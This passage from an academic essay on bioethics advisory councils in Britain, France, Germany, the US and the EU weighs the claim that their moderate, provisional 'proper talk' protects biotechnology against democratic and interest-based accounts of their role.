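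This openness also excludes some people. Someone who believes that destroying an embryo is killing, and that killing is not up for discussion, fails the test of temperament before anyone has considered the belief. Braun and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from a former chair of the HFEA, who told a House of Commons committee that members had to accept IVF and embryo research, and that nobody could do the job while "fundamentally opposed to the activities that we regulate".

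But the HFEA is a regulator whose members decide on licences under an Act of Parliament. A member who thought all embryo research wrong would presumably vote against every research licence, whatever the Act allowed. An advisory council has no such reason to exclude opponents, so the chair's remark is weak evidence about how governments choose advisers. Warnock's committee included dissenters, and the French rule guarantees places to religious traditions, at least one of which opposes embryo research outright.

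A supporter of the thesis could reply that councils admit opponents as long as they behave like moderates. Harvey and Salter (2012), in *Governing the moral economy*, describe a similar case in Britain, where a Nuffield working group on animal research included a representative of the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, heavily outnumbered by people from science. Harvey and Salter consider this a way of neutralising abolitionists by giving them a seat. It may have been, but if both excluding and including opponents count as evidence for the thesis, the choice of members cannot test it. One would have to know whether the abolitionist changed anything in the final report.

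The councils' conclusions, like their members, were moderate. A member of the CCNE described its positions as "precarious and reversible", because scientific knowledge and what society would accept were still evolving, and added that a position might no longer hold by 2007. A member of Germany's National Ethics Council said it wanted to start discussion and in no way claimed to give definitive answers. A member of the Nuffield Council said of its recommendations on setting up research that "this is not prescriptive", and explained that the recommendations set out issues for researchers to think about.

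The council's members were not trying to be the experts of the technical model, who establish the facts and tell ministers what follows. Braun and colleagues conclude that this modesty has political effects. If every limit on a technology is provisional, scientists who dislike a limit can wait for the next review, but the council does not offer a permanent ban to people who want one.

That is plausible, but one would also hope for such modesty from honest people advising on hard questions. The interviewees' remarks describe how they see their own opinions, but don't show how long the resulting limits last. A parliament can turn a tentative opinion into a criminal offence and leave that law in force for decades.

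### Teaching the public to talk

A council of about twenty moderate people cannot by itself change how a country argues. The claim therefore holds only if councils have a way to reach the public, and Braun and colleagues found one in each country.

Britain had the most elaborate arrangements. Between 1994 and 2007 the HFEA, sometimes with the Human Genetics Commission, held seventeen public consultations, usually by publishing a position paper and inviting comments. The Commission also tried open meetings, focus groups, more than a thousand personal interviews, a conference for 200 students, and a panel of people directly affected by genetic conditions.

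The researchers attended the CCNE's annual public conference in Paris in November 2004. School students were especially welcome and gave talks, for example comparing euthanasia for newborns with euthanasia for the elderly, or discussing patients who refuse treatment on cultural grounds. The organisers counted the event a success if the students realised that ethics means examining one's frame of reference and that it never reaches a final answer. "They have understood the difficulties and the problems," the facilitator said. Committee members also hoped that the students, whom they called "multipliers", would carry this way of thinking home to their families.

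Braun and colleagues call what the students were learning "proper talk", which is moderate, can continue indefinitely, and avoids both hostile camps and firm commitments. The experts teach people how to discuss an issue without telling them what to conclude, unlike the old practice of lecturing the public on science until it stops objecting. A student could leave the conference in favour of euthanasia or against it, but one who left certain of the answer had not learned the lesson.

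The method is familiar from seminar teaching, and teenagers benefit from learning to examine their assumptions. An objection to it therefore has to show that it makes some conclusions harder to reach. Braun and colleagues' best attempt to show this is their discussion of a German funding programme.

In May 2006 the German research ministry invited proposals for "discourse projects" on the ethical, legal and social questions of the life sciences. The projects were to reach students, apprentices, young professionals, teachers and social workers. Applicants needed experience of running discussions as well as scientific expertise, and the ministry wanted better methods of discussion more than recommendations. It did not prescribe what the young people should think, but its call opened by stating that advances in the life sciences bring promising new possibilities in diagnosis and therapy. Braun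 and colleagues argue that this was the only claim applicants had to accept, and that they could discuss anything except whether progress was coming and whether it was good.

The opening sentence shows what the ministry took for granted, but it is less clear whether that assumption bound anyone. A person can believe that gene therapy is promising and still want to forbid some uses of it, and the ministry warned in the same call of "grave" ethical, legal and social questions. Braun and colleagues do not report the ministry turning down an applicant for doubting progress, or participants in any project being steered away from the subject. The ministry also funded their own research, so it was at least willing to pay for criticism of this kind.

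### The expert as therapist

The most speculative step in the argument is about emotion. Older ethics bodies had tended to treat emotion as opposed to reason, but Braun and colleagues thought the British ones were starting to use it. In 2007 the HFEA consulted the public on embryos that combine human and animal material. Its new chair, Shirley Harrison, said the consultation was not a referendum and that the authority wanted to understand why people felt "worried or enthusiastic". Suzi Leather, a former chair, told a conference in Vienna the same year that feelings do not go away if you ignore them, and that people who do not speak about their emotions are "like unfinished prisoners".

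Braun and colleagues compare this with psychotherapy. The public talks about its feelings, and experts work out what lies underneath them and explain it back to the public. The comparison draws on Foucault's idea of pastoral power. A priest hearing confession guides people by getting them to examine their consciences aloud, and Foucault thought that doctors, therapists and the state had taken over much of this work.

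Leather's remark fits the comparison well, but Harrison's has a more ordinary explanation. The people who answer a consultation choose themselves, so counting their responses like votes would mainly measure which side had organised better. Reading their reasons is the obvious alternative. Another HFEA member, interviewed by the researchers, spoke of looking beneath the surface of public attitudes to find out whether hostility came from ignorance, from prejudice, or from "something there which needs to be addressed". That does sound like a therapist, but the same member added that the objection might turn into a tougher argument than the member could yet formulate. Someone who thinks the public may prove right is not simply treating its anxiety. Braun and colleagues describe their own evidence for this new kind of government as "early and anecdotal", and it should not be described as anything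 stronger.

### "Yes, but", and the price

Braun and colleagues credit the councils with discussing dignity, autonomy and the welfare of children as well as efficiency, letting the public express concerns, making some room for emotions, and not pretending that technical questions are free of values. These are basic features of the technologies of humility that Jasanoff wanted.

On this account, proper talk leaves no room for discussing who holds power or stands to make money, or for fighting for a political position. It also leaves no room for long-term limits to particular technologies, or for asking whether a society should develop a technology or make it available at all. Governments used to protect innovation by keeping the public out of the discussion, and on this account they now protect it by bringing the public in. Harvey and Salter quote a similar point from the *Economy and Society*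 article, that including ethical concerns and engaging the public do not "per se" challenge established power relations.

This claim goes further than the complaint that participation is a sham in which officials ignore the public. In Braun and colleagues' account, officials may listen carefully to the public and learn from it how to run the next discussion.

The sociologist Alan Irwin had already described part of this. *The politics of talk* (2006) examined the British controversy over genetically modified crops. As Braun and colleagues summarise him, government had adopted a new language of openness, transparency and public participation alongside the old ways of governing science, and had kept some old assumptions, including the "deficit model", the belief that people object to a technology because they do not understand it. In Irwin's account, then, the new talk was added to an older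 system that still does much of the governing. Braun and colleagues found the same openness in the ethics bodies, but they think that organising the talk has itself become a way of governing. Their claim is bolder and needs more evidence than Irwin's, because they have to show that the talk has an effect, not just that old assumptions survive.

The claim has some support from the French political scientist Dominique Memmi, whose work Könninger summarises. Memmi studied the CCNE alongside abortion and assistance in dying. She argues that since the 1960s and 1970s the French state has relied less on prohibiting and punishing what people do with their bodies, and more on conversations in which experts help them reach a reasonable decision for themselves. She calls this "governing through speech". In her view, a legal command can provoke resistance, whereas an ethical opinion encourages people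 to control themselves. Memmi reached much the same description of the CCNE in separate research, but she also started from Foucault's idea of government, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### What the evidence can bear

Braun and colleagues have good evidence that many members of ethics bodies valued moderation and avoided final answers, but much less evidence that this affected any technology.

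Thirty-odd interviews, spread over three countries and several bodies in each, are enough to find out how council members talk about their work but too few to measure how common an attitude is. Braun and colleagues write that "many" interviewees prized moderation but give no number. Some of the best material, from the Paris conference in 2004 and Leather's speech in 2007, falls outside the stated fieldwork period of 2005 and 2006. This does little harm, but it suggests that the researchers were collecting telling examples rather than drawing a sample.

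The British examples also mix different kinds of institution. Of the three main bodies, the HFEA is a regulator and the Nuffield Council is not run by a government. Only the Human Genetics Commission was plainly a government ethics council, and little of the quoted testimony comes from it.

A more serious gap is that the study covers only disputes that had a council. If embryo research would have gone ahead in Britain anyway, because patients wanted children, scientists wanted to work and most members of parliament had no objection, then proper talk accompanied the research without protecting it. Finding out whether it did protect the research would require comparing similar disputes with and without a council. The United States, where councils have repeatedly lapsed, might provide some cases.

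Könninger's later work discusses two councils that gave advice on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, in 2007. The CCNE published an opinion when France had protests against the technology, while Austria's bioethics commission published recommendations although Austria had no significant conflict over it. Councils sometimes give advice without such a conflict, so the existence of an ethics opinion does not show that a government is managing one. This does not refute the thesis, since a government may want to act before a conflict develops.

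Könninger counts a council as reflexive government only if it answers the problem the Hanover project had identified, in which a new technology causes alarm while people lose confidence in scientists' ability to govern themselves. She asked whether this was true of nanotechnology instead of assuming it. The condition matters because "ethics" can expand to cover almost anything, perhaps since nobody defines it. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, for example, Germany set up an ethics commission on energy supply. Its ministers had begun using the language of ethics a generation earlier, partly to keep the debate over genetic technology from becoming like the one over nuclear power.

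Dean gives two reasons for caution. He insists that programmes of government often fail, and Braun and colleagues observed the French students only on the day, without checking later what they had learned. In a 2007 book, Dean also complained that research in this tradition had neglected confrontation, sovereign decisions and the use of force. Means (2009), in a review titled *Mitchell Dean, Governing Societies*, describes the book as Dean's attempt to bring politics back into the subject. The complaint applies to the ethics councils, because parliaments vote while the councils deliberate, and the resulting laws carry penalties. An account that looks mainly at the councils' discussions can miss how disputes are settled and who wins.

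The material can also support a more favourable interpretation. Moore, one of the four, published *Public Bioethics and Deliberative Democracy* in 2010, the same year as the two joint articles. It draws on research into the same three British bodies and analyses their work as a form of deliberative democracy, in which citizens settle public questions by reasoning together.

### Four marks of proper talk

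Moderate talk can be a method of control or simply politeness, so it helps to say in advance what would count against the thesis. Braun and colleagues' description can be reduced to four features, each of which a researcher could check against a particular council's record.

| Mark of proper talk | What would fit the thesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments choose members for moderation | People who would fight for a position are kept off, or have no influence once on | Committed opponents sit on the council and change its advice |
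| Conclusions are provisional | Limits give way when researchers ask for more room | Limits hold for decades under pressure |
| Nobody asks whether to proceed | The council discusses only the conditions for going ahead | The council considers refusing a technology, and the government acts on its advice |
| The public learns to talk the same way | Participants come away with an appreciation of the difficulties | Participants reach a firm verdict and the organisers pass it on |

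The third mark should count most. A council could show the other three and still do its job very well, since judges are moderate, scientists revise their conclusions, and teachers encourage doubt. The charge that a council protects a technology depends on the council keeping refusal out of the discussion. If councils have regularly considered refusal, and governments have sometimes acted on it, the thesis is wrong on its main point.

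Such cases might still fit the claim if the ban is also provisional, or if one refusal makes the public readier to accept everything else. Either could be true in a particular case, but a supporter would need evidence for it, such as a ban that was lifted at the first request or opponents who dropped their other objections once they had won.

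## The defence of ethics councils as democratic reasoning

Braun and colleagues think that moderate talk protects technology from serious challenge. Defenders of the councils think that without such talk a divided country would get no law, or a much worse one. Some people believe that a week-old human embryo has a child's right to life, and others believe that it is a cluster of cells that might help to cure somebody. Neither group can prove the other wrong. Parliament cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because the research would then go on, as one side wants. Somebody has to find terms that most people on both sides can live with, and people who cannot state their opponents' case fairly are unlikely to find them. On this view, that is why governments appoint moderates.

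### Dividing a dispute among institutions

One version of this defence treats bioethics more as a practice of governing, with its own institutions, than as a branch of philosophy. On this view, it is more important for a council to help people who disagree reach decisions they can accept as legitimate than to find the right answer.

Much of this work consists of dividing a dispute among institutions. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 sets out the conditions in which a doctor may end a pregnancy, and two doctors judge whether a particular patient meets them. They do not have to settle the morality of abortion each time, which is debated in Parliament and in political campaigns. Fertility treatment is regulated in a similar way. Parliament fixes some rules by statute, the HFEA adds others through its licence conditions and code of practice, and clinics decide the rest.

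Keeping outright opponents off the HFEA's licensing committee is easier to defend if they can challenge the law itself elsewhere. Without that option, the arrangement would soon lose its legitimacy.

A parliamentary vote counts every opinion equally, including those based on a scientific mistake, so there is a case for first consulting an ethics council, whose members have to give reasons that others can test. The Nuffield Council, for example, has undertaken to welcome all views and to examine each for coherence and evidence. Belgium puts more weight on who takes part. Its advisory committee has thirty-five voting members, balanced between French and Dutch speakers, and each has a substitute so that every perspective is still represented when a member is ill.

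The weak point of this defence is that it relies on acceptance. People may stop objecting to a decision because they find the reasons for it good, or only because they are tired of objecting.

### A legitimate procedure instead of a correct answer

In *Political Bioethics*, the political theorist Gregg (2022) says more about what makes a decision legitimate, using the example of editing the genes of human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. Supporters point out that about 6 per cent of babies have a serious birth defect that is at least partly genetic. They also doubt that anyone can harm an embryo, because it has no experiences or desires. The Catholic Church objects to almost any intervention on embryos. Gregg thinks that no evidence will settle the disagreement, so a law cannot be "correct". It can still be "procedurally legitimate", as an election result is even for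 people who voted for the loser.

Such a procedure has to be what Gregg calls normatively thin. Rules for counting votes, for example, establish which party has won without favouring any party's programme, so people with very different values can agree to them. Gregg recommends combining two procedures that governments have so far used separately, expert committees and deliberative democracy. In deliberative democracy, a random sample of citizens hears experts with different views, argues among themselves and revises their opinions. Gregg wants both because experts alone may become benevolent guardians who take public questions out of citizens' hands, while lay people alone may repeat popular prejudices or get the science wrong. A majority then decides. The minority has to obey, but it can keep campaigning and may win next time.

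This procedure allows a majority to refuse a technology, for example by banning embryo editing, and the ban would be just as legitimate as a decision to permit it.

Gregg admits that the procedure is less than fair to people who take their politics from revealed truth and to people whose sense of identity depends on the outcome, and that both groups will reject it. The procedure also discounts "unreasonable" grounds, such as ignorance or bad faith, although Gregg concedes that nobody has a neutral test for these. Whoever decides which grounds are unreasonable could therefore exclude a view before the vote, and Braun and colleagues suspect councils of doing something very similar.

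The argument also has a gap. Gregg says that tossing a coin might be fairer than majority rule but would not be enough, because a good procedure also aims at wise outcomes. Yet Gregg holds that no independent standard exists for how wise a procedure is. A procedure's legitimacy then depends partly on a quality that people can judge only by the values they disagree about. Gregg also leaves the design of actual institutions to later work, so there is no track record to examine.

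### What the British bodies did with disagreement

The three British bodies in Braun and colleagues' study had already given up looking for a single moral truth. Moore found in his 2010 article that they preferred to represent the range of ethical positions on an issue and so prepare the public to debate it. He thinks this deals with some of the familiar problems of rule by experts.

But he argues that these problems are "transformed but not removed". Although the experts no longer tell the public what is right, they still have a large say in defining the positions. The bodies assume the authority to sort the public into groups and rank them. They also frame issues so that some worries appear properly ethical and others merely political, or likely to pass. The question of whether it is degrading to sell one's eggs would probably get a hearing, but the question of which clinics will make money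 from the trade might be treated as outside the body's remit.

Moore later argued in *Critical Elitism* that experts' authority ultimately depends on public judgement, exercised where people can realistically protest, oppose and scrutinise. If so, a moderate council deserves trust only when other people are free to oppose it forcefully.

### Three kinds of council

The political theorist Brown (2009), in *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics*, had already turned a similar idea into advice on how to design a council. Brown compares three traditions of political thought, which are simplified types, and a real council may borrow from all of them. Suppose a government asks each kind of council whether to allow gene editing in embryos.

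Liberals, in the sense used here, want the state to protect individual rights and stay neutral between ways of life. A liberal council would rely on ethics experts to apply standard moral principles, keep politics out as far as they could, and give ministers an objective recommendation. Brown thinks that mainstream American bioethics has long followed this model. Its fault is that it treats ethics as objective and citizens' views as mere preferences. Interest groups then look for experts who support them, and the supposedly neutral experts end up in partisan camps. Brown does credit liberals with noticing conflicts of interest that others would cover up in the name of reasonable agreement.

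A communitarian council would ask what gene editing does to families and shared values. Its members would draw on religion, literature and personal experience as well as argument, and they would look for an answer the whole community could accept. Brown likes communitarians' readiness to put technological change under some political control. But he thinks that a consensus often hides the power of the people who shaped it, and that communitarians have little to offer when a vote is the best way to decide.

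The republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, goes back to Machiavelli, and its modern version owes much to the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans think people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. On this view, a government may restrict what people do, provided they can effectively challenge the restriction. A republican council would therefore set out the competing positions on gene editing, add options that ministers had not considered, and point out who would gain power over whom, but it would leave most decisions to elected politicians.

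| Kind of council | Members | Main task | Attitude to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Experts in ethics, as free of politics as possible | Give ministers objective advice | Experts should reach one by applying principles |
| Communitarian | People who bring moral, religious and personal insight | Find an answer that the community can share | It is the goal |
| Republican | A balance of professions, social positions and political views | Widen public debate and the range of options | Useful as a hypothesis, but often a cover for power |

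Brown prefers the republican council. Its members would present different perspectives without acting as delegates for particular groups. Impartiality would be a property of the whole council, so individual members would not have to pretend to be politically neutral. Brown cites a 2005 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which recommended that officials not ask candidates for advisory committees about their politics before appointing them. Once appointed, members should disclose their views in a closed session, so that officials can add people to balance any strong opinions. Brown would also let the public challenge appointments.

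He distrusts the single agreed recommendation mainly because politicians can hide behind it. People may also obey it because it is official, whether or not they find the arguments convincing. The body closest to his model was the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001 and instructed to set out competing moral positions instead of seeking consensus. Brown suggests that its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy* was meant less to promote a policy than to persuade readers that a set of questions mattered.

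Brown also sees a role for people who do not want to deliberate. In July 2006 activists from the disability rights group Not Dead Yet interrupted the opening session of a bioethics conference, carrying signs and shouting "Nothing about us, without us!" Brown accepts that shouting slogans inside a council would obstruct its work, but he thinks that doing so outside can make a council answer to people it has overlooked.

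A council of this kind would still have some features of proper talk, since its members would discuss things moderately and its reports would settle nothing. But it could hardly widen the options without mentioning refusal, and it would not expect everyone else to talk as it did. As with Stirling's broad inquiries, a government could ignore the result unless voters, courts or protesters made it reconsider. Brown's preferred council therefore depends heavily on the political and social conditions around it, and he lists economic and social inequality among the things that stop people from challenging decisions.

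### Could anything count against the thesis?

A defender of the councils could object that the critics' theory fits every possible council, so we can learn nothing from it about any actual one. Critics can call it control whether a council excludes its opponents or includes them. They can also say that members who ignore the public's feelings are behaving like the old technical experts, and that members who listen are practising therapy.

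Foucault's broad idea of government makes these moves easy, because every way of running a discussion shapes how people behave, though Braun and colleagues do not make all of these moves.

Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, finds a similar problem in the social study of science, where many scholars say that science is essentially political. Brown credits this claim with helping to discredit the belief that science is free of values. But if science is always political, nobody can compare political science with non-political science, or study how science becomes political. Brown therefore separates politics from power. Power may be everywhere, but politics, as he defines it, happens only when people act deliberately, in a situation of power and conflict, to get decisions that bind everyone. A laboratory can therefore have political origins and effects while nobody in it is engaged in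 politics.

The same distinction would make Braun and colleagues' claim easier to test. Students may think critically about a teacher's authority and still find it legitimate, and Brown sees no hidden injustice there. He worries about cases where custom or ideology stops people from seeing that things could be different, so a conflict never comes into the open. He borrows the term "suppressed politics" for these cases. His example is the dissatisfaction of American women in the mid-twentieth century, which Betty Friedan called a "problem that has no name" before the women's movement made it a public issue.

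If a council protects a technology in the way Braun and colleagues describe, it is suppressing politics in this sense, and researchers could look for signs of it. Campaigners might stop organising after a consultation even though they had won nothing, or members of parliament might drop a proposed ban once a council took up the subject. If a council's report instead gave campaigners better arguments and more supporters, the thesis would be wrong about that council.

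Defenders may also find the theory unfair to council members, most of whom are presumably trying to help people think. Braun and colleagues can reply that they are describing the effects of councils, not the motives of members, since an honest and kind person can still help to keep a question off the agenda. This reply is fair, but it requires them to show those effects, and that is where their evidence is weakest.

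Brown gives a further reason why effects alone are not enough. Somebody who does not vote may have forgotten, been unable to leave work, or be protesting against the election. Each case means one vote fewer, but only the protester is making a political point. Similarly, a student at the French committee's conference in Paris who would not take a stand on euthanasia may just have found the question hard, as most people do.

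### Criticising a council without defining good ethics

Braun and colleagues count as ethical whatever the people involved call ethical, so a defender of the councils can ask how they would recognise a better one. Brown makes a general version of this objection in his 2015 essay. He thinks researchers who only watch how participants use a word give up the chance to question that use. He thinks they should state their own definition and let the participants challenge it.

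The objection is only partly right, because one can criticise a procedure without knowing what the right outcome is. A trial in which the defence never got to speak is unfair even if the accused was guilty. Much of Braun and colleagues' criticism of councils is of this kind. They point out what councils lack, such as room for political opposition, and a council that provided it would be better by their standard, whatever it concluded.

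They also leave out lasting limits, which are harder to defend in this way. Room for opposition is part of a fair procedure, but a lasting limit is a result, which may be bad. If Britain had permanently banned in vitro fertilisation in 1984, many couples would have remained childless for no good reason.

The complaint is stronger if it is about unequal treatment. If a council reconsiders every restriction after ten years but never reconsiders a permission, its modesty favours the people who want to go ahead. A council that reviewed both on the same terms would be less open to this complaint, although a government may find it much harder to withdraw a technology that people have come to rely on than to relax a ban.

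Brown's essay also partly supports the critics. He insists that self-government must aim at enforceable decisions, and he agrees with Stirling that people must at some stage close a question down. If citizens fail to reach such decisions, society changes anyway, and elites go on pursuing their own interests undisturbed. Activists might call political activity with no connection to an enforceable decision "just talk". Braun and colleagues make much the same complaint about discussion that can continue indefinitely. Anyone who cites Brown against them therefore has to show that the councils' discussions contribute to enforceable decisions.

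### A truce instead of agreement

These defences of the councils assume that discussion does some good even when people disagree deeply. Brownsword, in *Regulating the Life Sciences, Pluralism, and the Limits of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that this depends on the kind of disagreement. Deliberation is appropriate when people judge their own interests differently or interpret the same basic values differently. Two people who both believe in human dignity may disagree about whether paying egg donors violates it, but they can reason from that shared value. Brownsword distinguishes these cases from "open ethical pluralism", in which people do not share basic values. The dispute over the embryo looks more like a case of open ethical pluralism.

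The bioethicist Trotter (2006), in *Bioethics and Deliberative Democracy*, is more pessimistic. Following Thomas Hobbes, Trotter argues that reasoning has to start from premises, and that people get their moral premises from sources such as faith, upbringing and desire. An argument can only replace these premises with others that are just as contingent. Trotter concludes that anyone who announces a moral consensus is claiming power over the people who do not share it.

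Trotter's evidence includes a list of twelve points of consensus that another bioethicist, Jonathan Moreno, drew up in 1995. It begins with the rule that doctors should tell competent adult patients their diagnosis unless doing so is certain to cause immediate and severe harm. Yet many Chinese Americans, among others, thought that a family member should handle such matters and spare the patient the details. The example shows that bioethicists can mistake agreement among themselves for agreement in society, but not that discussion never changes anyone's mind.

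Trotter's alternative is a modus vivendi, a provisional arrangement that opposing parties accept because they can work with it, even though they disagree about the reasons for it. This would restrict governments much more than the modus vivendi that Braun and colleagues describe, because citizens or groups of citizens could veto an arrangement without having to show that their reasons were good. Many bioethicists would then spend their time explaining one moral tradition to people from another and helping the two sides negotiate.

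A truce over embryo research might let private laboratories carry it out and excuse objectors from paying for it through their taxes. That could satisfy people who mainly object to taking part, but not people who think the embryo is a person, because in their view the embryo is also a party and has had no chance to refuse. A truce requires some agreement about who the parties are, and people disagree about whether the embryo is one.

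Vetoes also protect those who benefit from the status quo. Trotter's American model is John Calhoun, who wanted states to be able to nullify federal decisions and was defending the interests of slaveholders. Trotter admits that it is hard to decide which groups should have a veto without blocking projects that would help nearly everyone. Gregg's majority rule avoids deadlock by overruling the minority. Warnock's fourteen-day limit was in one way the kind of workable agreement Trotter has in mind, but dissenting committee members had no veto.

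## Critics who ask whose interests ethics councils serve

A fair procedure can still suit some people better than others. Braun and colleagues describe a way of talking that protects technology in general, and their argument doesn't depend on anyone having planned it. Other critics name the people who benefit, such as scientists who wanted to keep legislators from regulating their research or officials who wanted to get a stalled policy moving. These claims are easier to check because people who work for a result tend to leave behind letters, minutes and colleagues who remember what they did.

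### John Evans on ends and means

In *Playing God?* (2002), the American sociologist John Evans studied how Americans argued about human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to 1995. He takes from Max Weber a distinction between "thick" and "thin" debate. In a thick debate, people argue about ends and means together, and might ask whether parents should choose a child's traits at all. In a thin debate, they take the ends for granted and ask which means serve them best. They might agree that the aim is to relieve suffering, then compare a gene therapy with a drug.

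Evans thinks that the American debate became thin because professions competed to control it. Geneticists had written openly about improving the human species. In the mid-1960s theologians began to challenge this goal. They alarmed the public, which led legislators to consider restricting some research. Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, recounts that the scientists then scaled down their claims, saying they only wanted to treat disease. They also lobbied against regulation and steered the subject towards government advisory commissions, which had little power.

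The commissions needed arguments that people of different faiths could accept. The Belmont Report had supplied some, and bioethicists developed them into four principles: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. According to Evans, these principles served as fixed ends that a commission could apply to any new technique without asking whether society wanted it. Kelly (2006), in *Toward an Epistemological Luddism of Bioethics*, gives an example of what this approach leaves out. Bioethicists have largely resisted letting people sell their organs, eggs or blood, but they have said little about the industry that profits from donated tissue.

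Evans dates the change to the early-1980s presidential commission's report on human genetic engineering. Capron largely agrees with Evans about what the report did but, unlike him, considers it a success because it headed off strict rules.

Evans based his account on a systematic analysis of publications from 1958 to 1995, including who cited whom. He also studied documents and interviews from a government commission and from a United Methodist Church commission on the same subject. The church commission is a useful comparison because it did not answer to the state. In an early summary, Evans reported that theologians had lost ground and that secular arguments that some acts are wrong in themselves had also become marginal, so a general decline of religion can't be the whole explanation.

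Citations can show whose arguments lost influence, but not whether anyone intended it. In *Playing God?*, a review of the book, Ritola describes the thinner debate as a side effect of competition between professions. That interpretation seems safer. The scientists meant to avoid regulation, and the larger questions dropped out of the debate because of how they did it.

Wolpe, a bioethicist, admired the book but thought Evans had built part of his conclusion, that bioethicists argue thinly, into his definitions. Evans does not count people who argue about ultimate ends as bioethicists, which excludes Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom nearly everyone in the field regards as founders. Ritola adds that Evans tends to treat reasoning about consequences as thin, although people who judge acts by their consequences can argue about which consequences are worth wanting.

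Wolpe also doubts that a public commission should discuss ultimate ends. In a liberal democracy, he suggests, people discuss them in newspapers, in churches and around the watercooler. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that commissions are shallow, but not to the complaint that scientists used them to keep decisions away from elected bodies.

But elected politicians did not always mind losing those decisions. Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*, writes that legislators feared getting drawn into the subject and doubted they knew enough to discuss it. When Congress did care, it acted despite the commissions. From 1995 it barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Embryo research is not quite the subject Evans studied, but the ban makes it hard to argue that advisory commissions generally shield research from legislators.

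### A council that argued about ends

Lammers asked what Evans would think of the President's Council on Bioethics, whose members did raise thick questions. President Bush announced the council in August 2001, in the speech that set out his rules for funding embryonic stem cell research, and named the physician and philosopher Leon Kass as its chair. Kass wrote in *Reflections on Public Bioethics* (2005) that the council sought "a richer bioethics", one that was genuinely public and not ruled by scientific and bioethical experts.

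The theologian Gilbert Meilaender, who served on the council from beginning to end, describes it in *On Bioethics in Public*, an essay in The New Atlantis. He accepts Evans's history and presents the council as a break with it. Kass liked to call it a council "on" bioethics rather than "of" bioethicists. Its members listened to specialists and then tried to do the ethical thinking themselves. At their first meeting, they spent a whole session on "The Birth-Mark", Nathaniel Hawthorne's story about a scientist who kills his wife by trying to remove her one blemish.

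Meilaender's main example of the council's approach is its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, which is organised around what people want from biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. In discussing drugs that dull traumatic memories, the council conceded that the wish to relieve terrible memories is "fully understandable", but asked whether people who took the drugs might become too comfortable with terrible things. A thin report would have covered only whether the drugs work, whether they are safe and whether patients consent. A neuroscientist who had briefed the council's members complained that they said nothing at the time and later "went ballistic".

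Critics accused the council of partisanship from the day it first met. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called it "a council of clones", meaning copies of Kass who leaned right and would reason from religion. Preston (2014), in *Bioethical Expertise and Government*, repeats a similar charge by Jonathan Moreno. The appointees included a conservative newspaper columnist and several young scholars from conservative think tanks, who Moreno thought had brought an agenda with them.

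Meilaender replies that the political scientist James Q. Wilson, one of the council's best-known conservatives, had defended human cloning in print. A journalist at the magazine *Reason* read what he could find of the members' work and predicted that they would split nine to nine on embryonic stem cell research. The council did divide deeply over its 2002 report on cloning, and Meilaender says no earlier national commission had been so divided.

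The council's members disagreed too much to have all shared Kass's views, but a divided council can still be stacked. If earlier commissions had few opponents of embryo research, a president could change the outcome by appointing opponents to half the seats. Supporters of the research would call this stacking, while opponents would call it overdue fair representation, and nobody has a neutral standard for how many opponents a council should have.

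Meilaender also points out that the council's critics had political aims. In 2006 Caplan e-mailed friends of his university's bioethics centre to say that its staff were making elected officials more likely to support embryonic stem cell research. Meilaender considers this legitimate, but hard to reconcile with complaints that other people had politicised bioethics.

The debate about ends had little visible effect on policy. Bush announced his funding rules five months before the council first met. In 2008 the council rejected the usual reason for treating people whose brains have permanently stopped working as dead, but replaced it with a more complicated one that left transplant surgery unchanged. A 2005 report, which examined four ways to obtain stem cells without destroying embryos and encouraged scientists to explore them, may have been more useful. One was roughly the method that later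 produced induced pluripotent stem cells, though Meilaender doesn't claim that the report led to the discovery. Judging by this record, Evans may have overestimated how much it matters whether a council argues thickly or thinly, and underestimated how much it matters whether anyone has to act on its arguments.

In June 2009 the Obama administration dismissed the council's members with a day's notice, nearly four months before their term was due to end. The administration wanted what Evans calls thin debate. A press officer said the council had been "a philosophically leaning advisory group" and that the White House wanted practical policy options.

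### Tallacchini on the outsourcing of values

In *From commitment to committees* (2009), the Italian legal scholar Mariachiara Tallacchini argues that European Union institutions took questions of value away from citizens and gave them to specialists.

Her main evidence is the European Commission's April 1991 policy paper on making European biotechnology more competitive. Some people wanted regulators to judge new products on their benefit to society as well as their safety, effectiveness and quality. The Commission rejected the idea because the uncertainty might drive investment elsewhere. It also complained that public debate would remain "ill-defined" until people separated different kinds of question. It put ethical considerations about human life in one category, and animal welfare, the environment, health and economic effects in others. Seven months later it appointed a group of advisers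 on the ethics of biotechnology.

Tallacchini calls what followed the "outsourcing of values". Legislators could now use ethical advice as they would a toxicologist's, without appearing to make a value judgement themselves. The Commission presented the group as a way of giving European integration a human and social side, but citizens had no part in it. In 1997 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) replaced it. The only public event in the new group's mandate was a round table, which Tallacchini says was open only to other experts.

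Like the French report of 1979, the 1991 paper is good evidence of motive, because officials wrote down an economic reason for managing the debate before they created the body. It doesn't show that citizens would otherwise have had more influence, since the Commission had not offered them any.

Tallacchini's second case is the 2007 regulation on advanced therapies, which are medicines made from genes, cells or tissues. Some members of the European Parliament objected to products that involve embryonic cells. Others replied that "personal ethical views" did not belong in the text, and that each country could impose its own restrictions. Tallacchini finds this alarming because citizens elect members of parliament to express their views, and nobody is left to represent citizens' values if members dismiss their own as merely subjective.

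This case fits Tallacchini's argument less well. Elected members made the decision and left the matter to countries with their own elected parliaments. A German who opposes embryo research may have more influence in Germany than in the EU as a whole. Tallacchini answers that citizens who disagree with their own country's policy then have no way to express their view at the European level. She wants the EU to have less "ethics" (her quotation marks) and more participation and constitutional reform.

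### Littoz-Monnet on officials who need a way out

The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet makes the most specific claim of this kind. She argues that officials call in ethics experts to regain control of an issue on which politicians can't agree, and she supports this with two main cases.

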